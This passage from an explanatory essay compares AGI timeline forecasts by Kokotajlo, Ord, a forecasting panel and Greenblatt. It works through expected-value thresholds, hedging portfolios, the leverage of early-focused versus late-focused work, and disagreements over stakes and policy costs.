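The panel's answers are fairly secure, even though its 12% is an extrapolation. The panel gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, so its probability for 2035 can't reach 30%, and it would fall below 5% only if it were less than half the estimate. Kokotajlo's support for the rebuild is less secure. A government needs the overall probability of AGI, including futures in which politicians slow AI down, and his 73% may assume that they don't. If it does, and the government sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AGI by 2035, his forecast implies only 51% overall, and none of the forecasts would support the rebuild.

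The probability also has to be for the event that causes the loss, which may not be AGI as any of the three define it. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said he forecasts transformative AI because work on AI safety must have had its effect by the time it arrives. A minister worried about unemployment would need a forecast for a different milestone.

For any date, the range of thresholds on which two forecasters disagree is exactly as wide as their date gap. Overlap limits the width of that range but doesn't determine whether a government's thresholds fall inside it. The idealized 4-year and 12-year forecasts overlap by 67%, and just before year 7 they give AGI a 66% and a 34% chance of having arrived. The two forecasters will therefore disagree about a precaution for that date only if its threshold is between 34% and 66%, which could be true of all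 the government's precautions or none of them.

The real forecasts show the same pattern. Kokotajlo and the panel agree about the emergency plan, even though their forecasts share at most 44% of their probability. The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ord may share up to two-thirds, but the two disagree about the rebuild.

The amount a government would lose by following the wrong forecast also matters. A government that follows the panel and rejects income support gives up $4.3 billion of expected benefit if Kokotajlo's probability is right. If it follows Kokotajlo and the panel's probability is right, it wastes $1.8 billion. A government that considers the two equally credible can average their probabilities, which gives about 42%. It would then pay for income support but not for the rebuild.

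### Projects that need AGI to come late

Some projects are useful only if AGI doesn't arrive for several years. Ord's example, in his essay for Forethought, is writing a book. Planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, getting it published and waiting at least another year for it to have much influence takes about five years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

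Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time to write another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve reached 50% at the end of 2030 and was then rising by about six points a year, so it gives about 51% by March 2031 and leaves the book with 49% of its value. His group's later forecasts would leave less. Even the early-2026 discount is much bigger than Ord's, but whether it should stop someone writing depends on what else they could do. To beat a project that delivers its value immediately, a slow project has to be more than 1/(1 − p) times as valuable if it finishes in time, where p is the probability that AGI arrives first.

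| | Kokotajlo | Ord | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value left in a five-year project | 49% | 80% | 97% |
| How valuable it must be, relative to an immediate one | 2.0 times | 1.25 times | 1.03 times |
| Value left in a project that pays off at the end of 2035 | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| How valuable it must be, relative to an immediate one | 3.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts therefore lead to different decisions about the book only if it would be between 1.25 and 2 times as valuable as the immediate alternative. Ord says it isn't uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. He guesses that, after allowing for AI timelines, a best option that takes five to ten years would still be the best about half the time.

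The 80% is a simplification because people may read a book for a decade, and AGI in year eight would cut off some of its influence. But Ord expects AGI to disrupt unfinished plans, which needn't make them worthless.

### Preparing for both early and late arrival

Ord thinks governments are prone to two mistakes when experts tell them the date is very uncertain. One is to believe whichever credible date they like best. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which he expects to happen only when it is too late for anything but hasty measures. He compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also think it may well not erupt. In the interview with Wiblin, he said the mayor should instead prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and start building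 earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

Ord recommends the same kind of portfolio for AI. He would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because society is least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this hedging, and that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far by betting on early AGI instead of only hedging against it.

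The rest of the portfolio is slow work, such as founding research fields and organisations, training students or rising through a government department. Some of this work compounds over time. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Ord also points out that the world may look very different if AGI arrives in 2035. China may have its own advanced chip industry, today's leading AI companies may have fallen behind, and high unemployment may have turned voters against AI. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people and companies now in charge.

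A simple model shows why a mix can beat a single bet. Assume that doubling the number of people preparing for a scenario always adds the same benefit, so that each extra person adds less than the one before. If a share x of people prepare for AGI by the end of 2035 and the rest prepare for later arrival, the expected benefit rises and falls with

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

This is highest when x equals p, so 73% of people would work on early arrival under Kokotajlo's forecast, 42% under Ord's and 12% under the panel's. Under all three, some people would work on each scenario.

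The model also implies that a newcomer should consider what everyone else is doing. If 80% of the field were already preparing for early arrival, even someone with Kokotajlo's forecast should send the next recruit to work on late arrival. Ord similarly wants the community to cover every plausible period while individuals specialise. He adds that someone who loses years of work to an early AGI may feel like a "chump" without having made the wrong choice.

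### The argument from leverage

In the comment mentioned earlier, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He agreed with much of Ord's essay but replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

His main argument is that work on early AGI has more leverage, meaning that the same amount of work achieves more if the scenario it targets comes true. His reasons are that few people are doing that work now and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present. He also considers early AGI more dangerous, and thinks most interventions achieve more when the danger is greater. He expects work aimed at early AGI to remain useful if AGI comes late, more than work aimed at late AGI would be useful if it comes early.

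To see how much leverage matters, suppose early-focused work achieves w units of good if AGI arrives within five years, late-focused work achieves one unit if it doesn't, and each achieves nothing otherwise. Early-focused work is better if pw is greater than 1 − p. On Ord's 20%, w must be more than 4. On Greenblatt's 50%, it need only be more than 1. (Greenblatt's milestone probably comes before Ord's, so the two probabilities are less far apart than they look.)

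| Leverage of early-focused work (w) | Expected good on Ord's 20%, early against late | On Greenblatt's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 against 0.80 | 0.05 against 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 against 0.80 | 1.00 against 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 against 0.80 | 5.00 against 0.50 |

The forecast changes the decision only in the middle row. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of early arrival by four, so a difference in leverage of more than fourfold can outweigh that change. For example, someone who gives early AGI a 20% chance and sets w at 10 favours early-focused work by 2.5 to 1, while someone who gives it a 50% chance and sets w at 2 favours that work by only 2 to 1.

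Greenblatt's point about late AGI further reduces the leverage that early-focused work needs. If that work still achieves half a unit when AGI comes late, the leverage needed on Ord's forecast falls from 4 to 2. But Ord gives some reasons to expect less of the work to remain useful. Plans tailored to today's companies may become useless, and people who warned loudly of imminent AGI may have lost their credibility by the time it arrives.

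Early-focused work may not have the higher leverage in the first place. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how much one can reduce the risk, but also on how good the future would be without a takeover. The two of them estimated the second part by multiplying four probabilities:

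- avoiding an extreme concentration of power
- avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics
- giving power to people with good enough values
- avoiding later failures in how people develop and reconcile their values

Taylor estimated that the future would be 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimated 1.54 times. On these figures, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) there than in the 2035 scenario, before allowing for how likely each scenario is. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. They doubt that donors do, because it is hard to spend very large sums well and quickly. They tentatively favour scenarios closer to 2045 for work that improves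 the future in ways other than preventing takeover. Greenblatt finds a version of this last argument the most persuasive objection to his own view, though he doesn't currently accept it.

The estimates are very rough. The Forethought note warns that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 ahead. The factors of 1.29 and 1.54 are also small compared with the fourfold effect of moving from Ord's probability to Greenblatt's. The more useful lesson is that leverage differs between a researcher and a donor, so people can't all use the same value of w to decide which scenario to work on.

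Ord came closest to answering Greenblatt in the July interview. According to Wiblin, Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. In his essay, Ord had already conceded that, for some work, neglect matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he rejected advice to take on only projects with quick results. He said the risk that AI comes first might cut the expected value of five years' work by 20%, or even by half, but that work could still be the better choice if its impact would otherwise be 10 or 100 times as large.

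That corresponds to the top row of the table, where late-focused work is the better choice under either forecast. Ord was willing to accept a 50% loss, which is also the loss Greenblatt's probability implies for a five-year project. Their remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people have a slow project that good. Both could be right, because Greenblatt was talking about most people and Ord about those with rare opportunities.

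### Disputes that only look like disputes about dates

One way to find out whether dates are causing a disagreement is to ask each person what they would do if they held the other's forecast. If neither would change their plans, they disagree about something else, such as costs, stakes or leverage.

The disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk was mostly about the stakes. The concerned group and the sceptics nearly agreed about the chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their final median probabilities of an existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. If both groups expect a precaution to remove the same fraction of the risk, and consider a catastrophe equally bad, the expected loss it prevents is about 167 times as large for the concerned group. A precaution with a threshold of 1% for that group would have a threshold of 167% for the sceptics, who would reject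 it even if they were certain of AGI next year. Arguing with them about timelines would therefore not change their decision.

People who agree about both dates and dangers can still disagree about how much harm a policy would do. Ord wants a moratorium on building superintelligence. One person might see little harm in that, while another counts every medical advance that more capable AI might have brought sooner. If the first puts the harm at a tenth of the loss prevented and the second at six-tenths, their thresholds for supporting a moratorium are 10% and 60%. They would disagree about it even if both gave superintelligence a 42% chance of arriving by 2035.

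People with very different forecasts can also want the same policies. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to affect the world gradually, as earlier technologies did, with steady economic growth. All five agreed that AI developers should be more transparent, that independent auditors should check them and that governments should become better at tracking AI progress.

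Measures like these are useful even if AGI is far away, because they also help with AI systems already in use. If a precaution has a benefit B whether or not AGI arrives, its threshold falls from C/L to (C − B)/L. Once B reaches C, the threshold is zero and the precaution is worth taking on any forecast.
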